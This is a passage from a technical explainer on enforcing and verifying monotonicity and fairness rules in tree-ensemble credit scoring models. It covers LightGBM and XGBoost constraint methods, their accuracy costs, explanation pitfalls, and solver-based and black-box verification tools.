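In the example above, the long-history leaf on the left could have had a value of 0.4 without breaking the rule, because nobody on the right scores less than that. The midpoint method lowered it by another 0.3 unnecessarily. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposed two less restrictive methods, which LightGBM now offers as "intermediate" and "advanced" alongside its "basic" midpoint method.

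Their example of the difference can be illustrated with income as the constrained input and credit history as the other. The first split gives low earners 0.3 and high earners 0.6. The second divides the high earners into those with a short history, at 0.5, and those with a long one, at 0.8. The program must then set a value for low earners with a long history, and 0.7 fits the data best.

| Method | Highest value allowed | Value given | Effect on training time |
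|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.45, the midpoint of the first split | 0.45 | None |
| Intermediate | 0.5, the lowest leaf among high earners | 0.5 | Very slight |
| Advanced | 0.8, the leaf for high earners with a long history | 0.7 | Up to about double in extreme cases |

The advanced method gets the right answer because it compares only leaves that the same applicant could reach with different incomes. Its drawback is that a new split on one side of the tree can change the bounds on the other side, so the program has to keep many bounds for each leaf and sometimes recompute them all.

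The looser methods matter less in practice than this example suggests. Auguste and colleagues tested them by predicting which of 48,842 people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Compared with the basic method, the best looser method reduced prediction error by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% when the model was most accurate. These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim in LightGBM's documentation that each step to a looser method "should significantly improve the results". The basic method is still LightGBM's default, so a developer who sets only the constraints gets the strictest version.

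The best version in that test also penalized constrained splits near the top of a tree. The penalty compensates for the way the program chooses each split, which is by its immediate gain, without accounting for how much the resulting bounds will restrict the splits below. Setting LightGBM's penalty to 2 avoids constrained splits on the first two levels, halves their gain on the third and reduces it by a quarter on the fourth. On the census data, the intermediate method with a penalty did almost as well as the advanced one.

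XGBoost has a related problem. Its faster training methods consider only a limited number of thresholds for each input, and the constraint can rule out all of them, which leaves the tree shallower than necessary. The documentation suggests considering more thresholds.

### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much predictive performance XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models lose under monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets. For each combination of dataset and program, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same data, inputs and range of settings.

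The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev reports the fall in AUC as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC, so a fall from 0.800 to 0.792 is 1%. To see how much of a difference was due to chance, Koklev redrew the test cases at random 1,000 times and compared both models on the same cases each time (a paired bootstrap).

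| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% | −0.5% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3%* | 2.9%* | 2.0%* |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8%* | 1.2%* | 1.2%* |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer loans) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2%* | 0.1% | 0.2%* |
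| Lending Club (online personal loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1%* | 0.0% | 0.1%* |

An asterisk marks a loss of accuracy whose 95% interval excludes zero. On the two large datasets, the loss never exceeds 0.2%. A consumer lender with a hundred thousand past loans therefore has little accuracy-related reason to reject monotonicity constraints.

AUC understates the worst case because it measures only ranking, and lenders also use the predicted probabilities, for instance to set prices. On the Polish data, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and actual outcome, rose by about 13% in all three programs. It never rose by more than 2% on the other datasets.

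Koklev suggests that the loss in predictive performance depends on how many inputs the developer constrains relative to the amount of data. That fits the Polish result, and it would explain why constraining 60% of the inputs barely reduced performance on Give Me Some Credit, which is 14 times larger. But five datasets are too few to separate this explanation from others. The Polish dataset is also the only one about companies, and its inputs are financial ratios, which may not affect risk in the same direction across their whole range.

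One of Koklev's own checks points to that second explanation. Koklev retrained the XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%. On the Polish data, reversing the constraints made the loss only 1.6 times as large. Koklev concludes that constraining these data in any direction substantially reduces AUC. But Koklev also advises developers to reconsider their constraints when the loss approaches that from reversed ones, and by that test some of the 41 Polish constraints look doubtful.

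The reversal test is also useful to a validator, since a large drop in accuracy after adding constraints suggests that someone set a constraint in the wrong direction. It will not catch every mistake, because one reversed constraint on a minor input may barely reduce accuracy.

The study used only one training/test split per dataset, so the intervals do not show how much the results would change with different training data. Results on lenders' own data may also differ from those on these much-studied public datasets.

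### Reasons that point the right way

To give reasons for a refusal by a tree ensemble, a lender needs a convention for dividing the gap between the applicant's score and the benchmark's among the inputs. A common convention uses Shapley values. The lender's software changes the applicant's inputs to the benchmark's values one at a time, in every possible order, and an input's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds.

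Without constraints, the average can hide a step in the wrong direction. Suppose an applicant has a low income and a short credit history, and the model gives these scores:

| | Low income | Benchmark income |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 600 | 590 |
| Benchmark history | 620 | 660 |

Raising income lowers the score by 10 points if it is done first and adds 40 if it is done after lengthening the credit history, so income contributes 15 points on average. Lengthening the history adds 20 points if it is done first and 70 if it is done second, an average of 45. The refusal letter would therefore list credit history first and insufficient income second. An applicant who responds by earning more, with the same short history, drops to 590.

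With a monotonicity constraint on income, the 590 cannot occur. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) proves that income's Shapley value can never have the wrong sign under such a constraint.

Checking a model's explanations is not a substitute for constraining the model. Chen trained an unconstrained neural network on the Give Me Some Credit data, then added one more payment 30 to 59 days late to a borrower's record. The predicted chance of default fell by 1.5 percentage points when it should have risen. Yet the Shapley value for that input rose, as if the extra late payment had increased the predicted risk, so a reviewer who looked only at the explanations would have missed the fault.

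#### The Equifax comparison

The best-known industry comparison is *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues. All six authors work at the credit bureau Equifax, and the constrained model they favour is the company's own product, a neural network called NeuroDecision.

The paper compares NeuroDecision, Equifax's model, with an unconstrained neural network that used the same 56 inputs, on data about subprime car loans. In the unconstrained network, a larger amount past due raised the score. The paper also reports that 99.79% of that network's reason codes differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order. This is weaker evidence against the unconstrained network than it appears, because the comparison treats NeuroDecision's codes as correct, and two sensible models could also disagree about the order of an applicant's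 top four reasons.

A second comparison tested NeuroDecision against XGBoost on 45,000 customers of a European lender. NeuroDecision with 30 inputs was almost exactly as accurate as XGBoost with 80. For one customer, the XGBoost model added points for a high ratio of loan payments to income. It would be absurd for a refusal letter to advise an applicant to raise that ratio. The example shows that such errors happen, but not how often. McBurnett and colleagues did not test XGBoost with its monotonicity constraints switched on, so the study gives no reason to prefer NeuroDecision to a constrained tree ensemble.

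They also report that unconstrained neural networks did worse than NeuroDecision in every test on later data. Koklev's results do not show this pattern for trees. The Lending Club models were trained on loans up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, and the constrained ones ranked borrowers no better than the others.

Even NeuroDecision's reasons were not always useful to an applicant. For the example European customer, the top three reasons combined housing type with income, housing type with loan amount, and the customer's age with the age of their oldest contract. Even if the model is monotone in these combinations, an applicant may not be able to tell from them what effect a higher income alone would have.

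### Where a correctly set constraint still fails

The guarantee applies to two applicants who are scored by the same model, both have a numeric value for the constrained input, and differ only in that value. Pairs of real applicants often don't meet these conditions.

XGBoost's monotonicity constraint compares lower numbers with higher ones, so it doesn't cover missing values. In the tree that gives −0.2 to incomes below 300 and 0.4 to the rest, blanks may also get 0.4 because past borrowers with no recorded income repaid well. Someone who earns 250 would then score higher by leaving their income blank. The developer can replace blanks with the least favourable value before training, but this penalises people who have a good reason for not having the information.

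By default, LightGBM treats unrecorded entries in sparse tables (a compact format that stores only some of the values) as zeros, according to its *Advanced Topics*. An applicant whose late payments nobody recorded then looks like one who has never paid late. An optional setting treats all zeros as missing instead, so an applicant who has never paid late follows the branch for missing values.

A constraint needs an order, so it cannot be applied directly to unordered categories such as job types or regions. LightGBM cannot constrain an input marked as categorical, and H2O, another machine learning program, allows constraints only on numerical columns, according to its documentation page *monotone_constraints*. Developers sometimes get round this by numbering the categories. That works for two categories. For example, if wages are coded 0 and pensions 1, a constraint of 1 ensures that switching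 from a wage to a pension of the same size never lowers the score. With more categories, it works only if the numbers follow a meaningful order. If software numbers education levels alphabetically, a bachelor's degree comes before high school, and the program will enforce that incorrect order.

LightGBM can fit a linear formula in each leaf instead of a single value. According to its documentation, monotonicity constraints then apply to the choice of splits but not to the formulas, so the score can fall within a leaf as income rises.

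A lender that uses separate models for different segments of applicants can violate a monotonicity constraint even if each model satisfies it. Suppose one model scores applicants with less than two years of credit history and another scores everyone else, and both are monotone in the length of that history. An applicant with 23 months gets 640 from the first model, but a month later gets 615 from the second. This problem arises only when a change in the constrained input can move someone to another segment, so dividing applicants by region would not affect a constraint on credit history. To prevent the drop, the lender has to compare the two models at the boundary or train a single one.

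#### Inputs computed from one another

Credit models often include several inputs based on the same facts, such as a borrower's credit limit and utilisation, which is the card balance divided by that limit. Suppose a model predicts the log-odds of default and is constrained so that higher utilisation never lowers the prediction, but has no constraint on the limit. A customer owes 3,000 on a card with a limit of 5,000, and the bank raises the limit to 10,000.

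| | Before | After | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 60% | 30% | −0.3 |
| Credit limit | 5,000 | 10,000 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | +0.1 |

The customer owes no more than before and uses half as much of the available credit, but the predicted odds of default rise by about 11%. The model still obeys its constraint, which covers only changes in utilisation at a fixed limit. If the balance is also an input, the constraint never applies to a comparison between two real customers, because customers with the same balance and limit must have the same utilisation.

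The developer can fix this by constraining the model so that a higher limit never raises the predicted risk. Both changes then move the prediction in the same direction or leave it unchanged. If customers with very high limits default more, the constrained model can't reflect that. The developer could instead drop the limit as a separate input.

In general, to enforce a rule about a fact such as income, the developer lists every input computed from it, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and works out which way each one moves when income rises. If the model constrains each input in the matching direction, a higher income cannot hurt the applicant. An unconstrained input leaves a gap in this guarantee, as the credit limit did.

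### When one input must count for more than another

A single change can move two correctly constrained inputs in opposite directions. The Give Me Some Credit data have separate counts of payments 30 to 59 days late, 60 to 89 days late, and 90 or more days late. When a payment goes from 59 to 60 days late, the first count falls by one and the second rises by one. The predicted risk can then fall even if both counts have the right constraint.

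Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, found exactly this. They trained a model that adds up a separate risk contribution for each count:

| Number of late payments | 30 to 59 days | 60 to 89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one late payment of each kind has a risk of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the mildest one goes unpaid for another month, the borrower has none of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third, and the longer delay lowers the risk to 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4.

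The missing requirement is pairwise monotonicity, which means that one input must matter more than another. Let r(a, b, z) be the predicted risk, where a is the more serious count, b the less serious one and z everything else. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires

r(a + c, b, z) ≥ r(a, b + c, z) for every a, b and z and every c > 0.

The weak version requires this only when a and b are equal. Chen and Ye recommend it for comparing recent late payments with old ones, because a first old late payment may reasonably matter more than a fifth recent one. The model in the table satisfies the weak version, since each row rises from left to right. It violates the strong version because a second payment 60 to 89 days late adds only 0.3, less than the 0.8 added by a first payment 30 to 59 days late.

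Chen and Ye prove that a model of this additive form must have the problem if the effect of the serious count ever levels off completely, unless the mild count has no effect. They used a small neural network to handle the three counts together and penalised violations in training until none remained at the points they checked. In the new model, the extra month raises the risk from 3.1 to 3.2. The AUC was 80.2%, compared with 79.5% for an unconstrained neural network, so the fix did not reduce accuracy on this dataset.

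Chen found that even when a model has strong pairwise monotonicity, explanations based on Shapley values can give each serious late payment less weight than each mild one. In Chen's example, four serious late payments get 2.7 in total, or about 0.7 each, while one mild late payment gets 1.3. Chen warns that customers could conclude that longer delays matter less. A refusal letter that ranks reasons by their totals would still put the serious late payments first, so the risk is mainly in more detailed explanations. Chen prefers integrated gradients, but that method needs a smooth model, so it does not work on trees.

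XGBoost and LightGBM have no setting for pairwise monotonicity, but a developer can get the strong version by changing the inputs. The three new inputs are the numbers of payments at least 30, 60 and 90 days late, each with an ordinary constraint that a higher count never lowers the predicted risk. When a payment passes 60 days, the first count stays the same and the second rises by one, so the predicted risk cannot fall. The developer has to remove the three original counts, because otherwise one of them would still fall as the payment got later.

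## Proving that a trained model obeys a rule for every applicant

A validator who receives a finished model may not know whether the developer set the constraints correctly, or set any at all. The trees contain enough information to find out. Take a small model that predicts the log-odds of default from two inputs, credit card utilisation u (in per cent) and the number of late payments d. The rule is that higher utilisation must never lower the predicted risk. The model has two trees:

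- Tree 1 gives −0.4 if u is under 50 and 0.3 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 0.5 if d is at least 1. If d is 0, it gives −0.2 for u under 70 and −0.3 otherwise.

The thresholds divide all possible borrowers into six regions, and everyone in a region gets the same sum:

| | u under 50 | u from 50 to under 70 | u of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| One or more | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

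For a borrower with no late payments, the predicted risk falls from 0.1 to 0.0 when utilisation reaches 70. Two such borrowers, one at 69 and one at 70, are a counterexample, so the model breaks the rule.

Now suppose training had added a third tree, which gives −0.05 if u is under 70 and 0.1 otherwise:

| | u under 50 | u from 50 to under 70 | u of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | −0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
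| One or more | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both rows now rise from left to right, so the model obeys the rule. Tree 2 still falls by 0.1 at 70, but tree 3 rises by 0.15 at the same point.

### Checking one tree at a time

If higher utilisation never lowers the output of any single tree, it cannot lower the total, so a validator can prove the rule by checking each tree separately. In the three-tree model, tree 2 fails this check, but the model as a whole still obeys the rule. A failed check therefore gives the validator a reason to look further, but does not show that the model breaks the rule.

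Checking one tree is easy. A program tests every pair of leaves to see whether two borrowers who differ only in utilisation could land in them, with the lower-utilisation borrower getting the higher value. In tree 2, the leaves worth −0.2 and −0.3 are such a pair. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, which make 496 pairs, so a hundred such trees have fewer than 50,000 pairs.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, measured how much time is saved by checking each tree separately. The model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees with four inputs, trained under a monotonicity constraint. It predicts ground movement in earthquakes, but the method depends only on the trees. Proving the model monotone took 480 seconds by comparing two copies of the whole model, and 0.6 seconds by checking all 100 trees separately.

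The per-tree check suits models trained under a constraint, because the training program enforces it within every tree. If one tree fails, the developer most likely attached the constraint to the wrong column or forgot it. An unconstrained model will usually fail on many trees, and the validator then needs another method.

When only a few trees fail, checking them in groups can help. For borrowers with no late payments, trees 2 and 3 together give −0.25 when utilisation is below 70 and −0.20 when it is 70 or above. For everyone else, they give 0.45 below 70 and 0.60 at 70 or above. The pair is monotone and so is tree 1, which proves the rule for the three-tree model. Finding a grouping that works takes trial and error, and sometimes only the whole ensemble works.

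### Stating a rule for a solver

To check a whole ensemble at once, validators can use a solver. This is a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Kumar used Z3, a widely used solver of the type called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories). For the toy model, the steps are:

1. Write each tree as nested conditions. Tree 2 becomes "if d < 1, then (if u < 70, then −0.2, else −0.3), else 0.5".
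2. Create two borrowers, with inputs (u₁, d₁) and (u₂, d₂), and set the range of each input.
3. Describe a violation: d₁ = d₂, u₁ < u₂ and f(u₁, d₁) > f(u₂, d₂), where f is the sum of the trees.
4. Ask the solver for a solution.

On the two-tree model, the solver returns a pair such as u₁ = 69, u₂ = 70 and d = 0. On the three-tree model, it reports that there is no solution, which proves that the model obeys the rule. The solver can rule out many pairs of borrowers at once instead of trying each one. In the two-tree model, for instance, if it assumes at least one late payment, tree 2 gives both borrowers 0.5 and tree 1 can only favour the one with lower utilisation, so the solver discards all these pairs in one step.

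Other rules need a different third step. For the age comparison in Regulation B, that step describes an elderly applicant who scores lower than an otherwise identical younger one. A lender might also want to be sure that every borrower with no late payments and utilisation below 10% gets a predicted default risk of at most 20%, and that query needs only one borrower. A monotonicity constraint can't guarantee this second rule, because it fixes the direction of an input's effect but not the level of the score. Kumar tested three rules that limited the output level in part of the input space, and the constrained XGBoost model broke all three.

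One of these tests shows why running many trials is a poor substitute for a proof. Kumar ran an unconstrained model on a grid of 200 values for each of the four inputs, 1.6 billion points in all. This took 184 seconds and found no violation of one of the rules. The solver found a violation of that rule in 0.19 seconds, in a region of the input space narrower than a grid step.

A better grid would take one value from each interval that the thresholds create, as the six-region tables above do, because the score can change only at a threshold. This gives an exact answer when the model is small. But a model with 20 inputs and 50 thresholds on each has 51^20 regions, or about 10^34, which is too many to check.

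### Why an ensemble is harder than a tree

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether changing one chosen input can flip a tree ensemble's decision, even if no tree is more than three levels deep. A method that was fast on every such ensemble would also give fast solutions to many well-known problems for which none has been found. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to trees with a single split.

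The proof turns an old puzzle, whether some of a given set of numbers add up to an exact target, into a scoring model. Suppose four trees each test one yes-or-no input and add 3, 5, 9 and 14 points for a yes. A fifth tree tests a protected trait and subtracts 17.5 points for one group and 16.5 for the other. The model approves anyone with a total above zero. If an applicant's first four trees add up to 14, the total is −3.5 or −2.5, and the model refuses the applicant in either group. If they add up to 19, the total is 1.5 or 2.5, and it approves the applicant in either group. The trait changes the decision only if the points add up to exactly 17, as 3 and 14 do. With a hundred very large numbers in place of these four, no known method always finds such a combination quickly.

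In this example, the trait clearly affects the score, because one tree tests it. It is harder to determine whether the effect ever moves a score across the cutoff. A validator who has to prove that a model does not use an input can often avoid this problem by searching the model file for splits on that input. If there are none, the proof is complete, though other inputs may still carry the same information, as with sex in insurance.

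NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real models are much easier to verify. Even when the search is hard, anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by scoring the two applicants. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm, because a second validator has to trust the solver or repeat the search.

### Usable answers before the search finishes

VoTE, an early verification program, listed every combination of leaves an applicant could reach and checked the property on each. The number of combinations grows exponentially, and Devos and colleagues noted in 2020 that VoTE had difficulty with data that had many inputs. Their program, Veritas, searches for the worst violation and keeps a running estimate of how bad it could be.

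For the two-tree model, a violation is a pair of borrowers who differ only in utilisation, where the one with lower utilisation has the higher predicted risk. The worst violation is the pair with the largest gap in predicted risk. Veritas chooses leaves one tree at a time and assumes the most extreme leaves still available for the trees it has not reached.

- Before it has chosen any leaf, the difference could be at most (0.3 + 0.5) − (−0.4 − 0.3) = 1.5.
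- In tree 1, the best choice is to put both borrowers on the same side of 50, where the tree adds nothing to the difference. The most that tree 2 could add is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.
- In tree 2, one borrower cannot get 0.5 while the other gets −0.3, because they have the same number of late payments. The best remaining choice is −0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.1.

The upper bound is now 0.1, and the borrowers at 69 and 70 reach it, so 0.1 is the exact answer. On a large model, time may run out before Veritas finds the exact answer, but the bounds are still valid. Suppose a lender tolerates differences of up to 0.05. If the upper bound is down to 0.04, the validator has proved that the model stays within the limit. If Veritas has found a pair with a difference of 0.06, the model fails. If the largest difference found so far is 0.02 and the upper bound is still 0.3, the validator can't yet tell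 whether the model passes.

To find concrete pairs early, Veritas at first gives less weight to its optimistic estimate for the remaining trees, so it completes some combinations quickly instead of comparing many partial ones. Devos and colleagues tested it on thousands of randomly generated questions about models with 25 to 500 trees, allowing 30 seconds per question. On three of the four datasets, the gap between the bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. That gap is often too wide to settle a strict rule, but a validator can run the search for much longer.

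### Whether a protected trait can change the decision

Ahmad and colleagues wrote a faster program, SensPB, for feature sensitivity. For each of two applicants, it creates one yes-or-no variable per threshold to record whether the input is below that threshold. Every variable must match between the two applicants except those for the protected trait. SensPB also rounds the leaf values, always in the direction that makes a violation easier to find, so if it finds no violation, there is none. It may report a pair whose scores differ by slightly less than a violation requires, but the validator can catch this by scoring the pair.

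In the experiments, two applicants counted as a violation only if one had a predicted probability of at least 0.65 and the other at most 0.35, so small shifts around 0.5 did not count. Ahmad and colleagues tested each model's inputs one at a time, with a one-hour limit per test. The table gives the average time per input for some of the larger models, which are named after public test datasets, none of them about credit.

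| Model | Trees | Depth | Inputs | SensPB | General SMT encoding | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 6 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 s | Over an hour | Out of memory |
| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 s | Over an hour | Over an hour |

For some inputs of the IJCNN and Higgs models, SensPB also reached the time limit. The comparison puts Veritas at some disadvantage because it searched for the largest possible difference, which is harder than finding any pair with a set gap. The number of trees seems to affect running time less than their depth and the number of inputs do. On a model with 200 trees of depth 6 and only 10 inputs, trained on artificial data, SensPB took 16 seconds on average.

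SViM, a program by Varshney and colleagues, handles up to 800 trees of depth 8 and is about ten times faster than earlier methods. They tested it on 36 ensembles from 18 datasets. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints when some of the values must be whole numbers. Much of its speed comes from leaving out leaves that cannot contribute to the difference between the two applicants' scores. If no test on the way to a leaf involves the protected trait, either both applicants reach that leaf or neither does, so its contribution cancels out. In the five-tree example above, only the fifth tree tests the trait, so the other four cancel out. In practice, a large share of leaves cancel in this way.

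Lenders need to adapt both programs to their own cutoff. The definitions place the cutoff at a probability of 0.5, but a lender may refuse anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. If changing an applicant's age moves the risk from 9% to 11%, the decision flips, but the standard test does not detect this because both figures are far below 0.5. This lender would need to replace the cutoff of 0 in log-odds with ln(0.1 / 0.9), about −2.2, and choose a gap suited to that range.

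The validator also has to decide which inputs may change together, since both programs accept a set of inputs as well as a single one. If a model includes both age and whether the applicant is retired, changing age alone can turn a retired applicant into a 30-year-old pensioner, or a young worker into a 70-year-old who is still marked as working. Allowing both to change tests the effect of age more completely, but lets the solver combine them in ways that make no sense.

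### Counterexamples that describe nobody

A solver treats any combination of values within the permitted ranges as a possible applicant, even a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, so its counterexamples can be unrealistic. Varshney and colleagues show this with images of handwritten digits. One of their counterexamples is a pair of meaningless blobs that the model classifies as a 3 and an 8. Unrealistic counterexamples also occur with ordinary tabular data.

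A bare "yes, the model is sensitive" can therefore be misleading, because the only violations may involve combinations of values that no real person could have. A "no" holds for all real people, because the check covers every combination of values, including theirs.

Varshney and colleagues propose two ways to keep counterexamples realistic. The first is to look for the most plausible pair of applicants. For each input, the program calculates the share of the training data that falls between neighbouring thresholds. It then multiplies the shares for all the inputs of both applicants and selects the pair with the highest product. In practice it adds logarithms, because the solver needs a sum.

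The first approach treats the inputs as independent, so it works poorly when they are closely related. If 5% of past applicants were under 22 and 20% had more than 25 years of credit history, it gives that combination a plausibility of 1%, although nobody can have both. The second approach handles such cases better because a solver looks for boxes in the input space that contain no training data, such as "age under 22 and history over 25 years", and the search for violations then skips them.

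The second approach risks excluding boxes that real applicants could fall into, just because no past applicant did. For example, a lender's data might not include any recent immigrants with a high salary and no local credit history, especially if the lender kept data only on people it approved. After such exclusions, a result of "no violation found" covers only applicants who resemble past ones. Models are also most likely to behave strangely where data are scarce. The counterexamples that Kumar examined lay in thinly populated regions at the edge of the area each rule covered.

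For a legal rule that protects every applicant, it is safer to exclude only cases that logic or the law makes impossible. A condition such as "length of credit history ≤ age − 18" removes most of the absurd pairs in a test of age, and an examiner can judge whether it is true. The plausibility score is more useful for deciding which violations to investigate first.

### How much of the input space breaks the rule

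Zhao and colleagues wrote a program called BoxQTE to measure the share of possible inputs for which changing a protected trait can flip the decision. It uses a solver to find pairs of regions that contain a violation, works out which part of the first region is affected, and adds up the volumes. It also keeps upper and lower bounds on the share, which narrow as it works through the regions from largest to smallest.

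They trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets often used in fairness research:

| Dataset and prediction | Trait | Share of inputs affected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing: will the client open a deposit? | Age | 8.17% | 102 s |
| COMPAS: will the defendant reoffend? | Race | 2.85% | 34 s |
| German credit: is the applicant a good risk? | Gender | 2.19% | 31 s |
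| COMPAS | Gender | 1.46% | 34 s |
| Census: does the person earn over $50,000? | Age | 0.36% | 26 s |
| Law school: results of law students | Race | 0.09% | 226 s |
| German credit | Age | 0.04% | 27 s |

For race and gender in the census model and gender in the law school model, the share was zero and the program took less than a tenth of a second, presumably because no tree tested those inputs. A yes-or-no check would give the same answer for age and gender in the German credit model, although the fault involving gender covers about 50 times as much of the input space as the one involving age.

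BoxQTE can also let the other inputs differ slightly, so that it compares similar applicants as well as identical ones. Zhao and colleagues tried 25 settings, and it finished all of them within the ten-minute limit, taking 131 seconds on average and over nine minutes for the slowest. However, these models are small, and they expect the computation to grow steeply with the size of the ensemble.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count regions instead of measuring their volume. Their program, XCount, splits the problem by the values of the protected trait, counts the affected combinations of the other inputs in each part, and uses random sampling to avoid counting the same region twice. In their experiments, the estimate was guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

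XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the best alternative. The test cases used models of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. Once a model had more than 400 different thresholds, XCount solved fewer than half of the cases. Even models trained on the census data, which has only 14 inputs, had up to 712 thresholds.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on no more than 1% of the input space. With a 10% margin of error, a bank would need an estimate of 0.9% or less to show this, and the estimate would still have up to a one-in-ten chance of being wrong by more than the margin, though the bank could reduce that chance by running the program for longer. The bigger problem is that the percentage depends on what is counted. In the toy model, suppose a fault affected only borrowers with utilisation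 from 50 to 70. That band covers a third of the regions for any number of late payments and a fifth of the range from 0 to 100, but perhaps 5% of the lender's customers. If training added a split at 60 that made almost no difference to any score, the affected share of regions would rise from one in three to two in four.

The count also depends on how much the trait may change. In their main experiments, Naik and colleagues allowed it to cross only one threshold. For a model with age thresholds at 30, 40, 50 and 60, this setting compares a 35-year-old with a 45-year-old but not with a 65-year-old, so a low count is weak evidence that age has little effect.

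Region counts are more useful for comparing versions of the same model. Naik and colleagues trained models on the census data with increasing regularisation, a penalty on complexity. They counted regions using the combined thresholds of all the versions. The number of sensitive regions fell as the penalty rose, with little loss of accuracy. A developer could use such a comparison to choose how much regularisation to apply.

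Without either program, a firm can find out how many existing applicants a fault affects by changing the trait in each applicant's record, scoring the record again and counting the decisions that change. The solver-based methods matter for future applicants, who may differ from past ones.

### Testing without access to the trees

An outside auditor often can't obtain the trees and can only submit applicants and read the scores. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) describes a way to search for violations in this case. The program scores random applicants with the hidden model and trains a single decision tree to imitate its scores. A solver then searches the tree for pairs of applicants that break monotonicity, and the program tries those pairs on the hidden model. If the hidden model breaks the rule too, the program has found a real counterexample.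 If not, it adds the results to the training data, retrains the tree to imitate the model better, and searches again.

On 90 models, this method found violations more effectively and faster than two kinds of random testing. But if the solver finds no violation, it has proved only that the imitation is monotone. In the two-tree model at the start of this section, the drop at a utilisation of 70 is only 0.1 and affects only borrowers with no late payments. An imitation that splits on utilisation at 50 and on late payments would reproduce most scores well but miss the drop, so it would pass the check.

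Zhao and colleagues showed how much such testing can miss. They ran four testing programs for an hour on each of their models. In the law school model, where changing race could flip the decision for 0.09% of inputs, two programs found no violations and the other two found 75 and 18,481.

The conclusion an auditor can draw from finding no violations depends on how they chose the test cases. If they drew 10,000 applicants at random from a defined population and changed the same input for each, they can be 95% confident that the change causes a violation for fewer than about 3 in 10,000 people in that population, or up to about 300 in a million. This conclusion covers only the change they tested, so raising everyone's income by 10% doesn't show whether raising it by 50% would cause violations. If a program chose the cases by searching for violations, as Sharma and Wehrheim's does, it is more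 likely to find one, but this calculation no longer applies.

Tests that find no violations are therefore reasonable evidence that violations are rare among typical applicants, but an auditor who has to prove that a rule holds for every applicant must request the model's decision trees.

### What a certificate leaves out

A solver proves a statement about its own copy of the model, so any mistake in copying can invalidate the proof. Kumar warns about two such mistakes. One is leaving out the starting value that XGBoost stores separately from the trees, which shifts every score by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect monotonicity, but it can invalidate any proof that involves a cutoff.

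The other concerns rounding. XGBoost stores numbers in a 32-bit format, in which 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015. It rounds an applicant's debt ratio of exactly 0.1 the same way, so the ratio equals a threshold of 0.1 and the applicant goes right. A solver that compares the unrounded ratio with the stored threshold sends the applicant left. Kumar avoided this by rounding both numbers to 32 bits, and confirmed every counterexample by scoring it with the real model. Checking counterexamples catches false alarms but not missed violations, so the validator should also compare the copy's scores with the model's for a large sample of applicants, including some whose values fall exactly on a threshold.

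Rounding also affects the sum of the trees. If every tree is monotone and the software always adds them in the same order, the rounded total is monotone too, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold when one tree isn't monotone and another makes up for it, as in the three-tree model. Two totals that are equal in exact arithmetic can then come out in the wrong order, though the difference will be tiny and matter only to someone right at the cutoff.

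A proof also covers only the inputs that the validator described. Kumar's proofs apply within set ranges, which include all but two of the 7,291 cases in the data. The encoding has no branch for missing values, so a lender that scores applications with blank fields would have to add one.

Input processing can stop a correct proof about a model from applying to actual applicants. Capping utilisation at 100 is harmless, since it never puts a higher value below a lower one. But some systems record "no credit card" in the utilisation field with a code such as 999, which doesn't measure utilisation. A model that is monotone in utilisation then treats a person without a card as at least as risky as someone who has used their whole limit.

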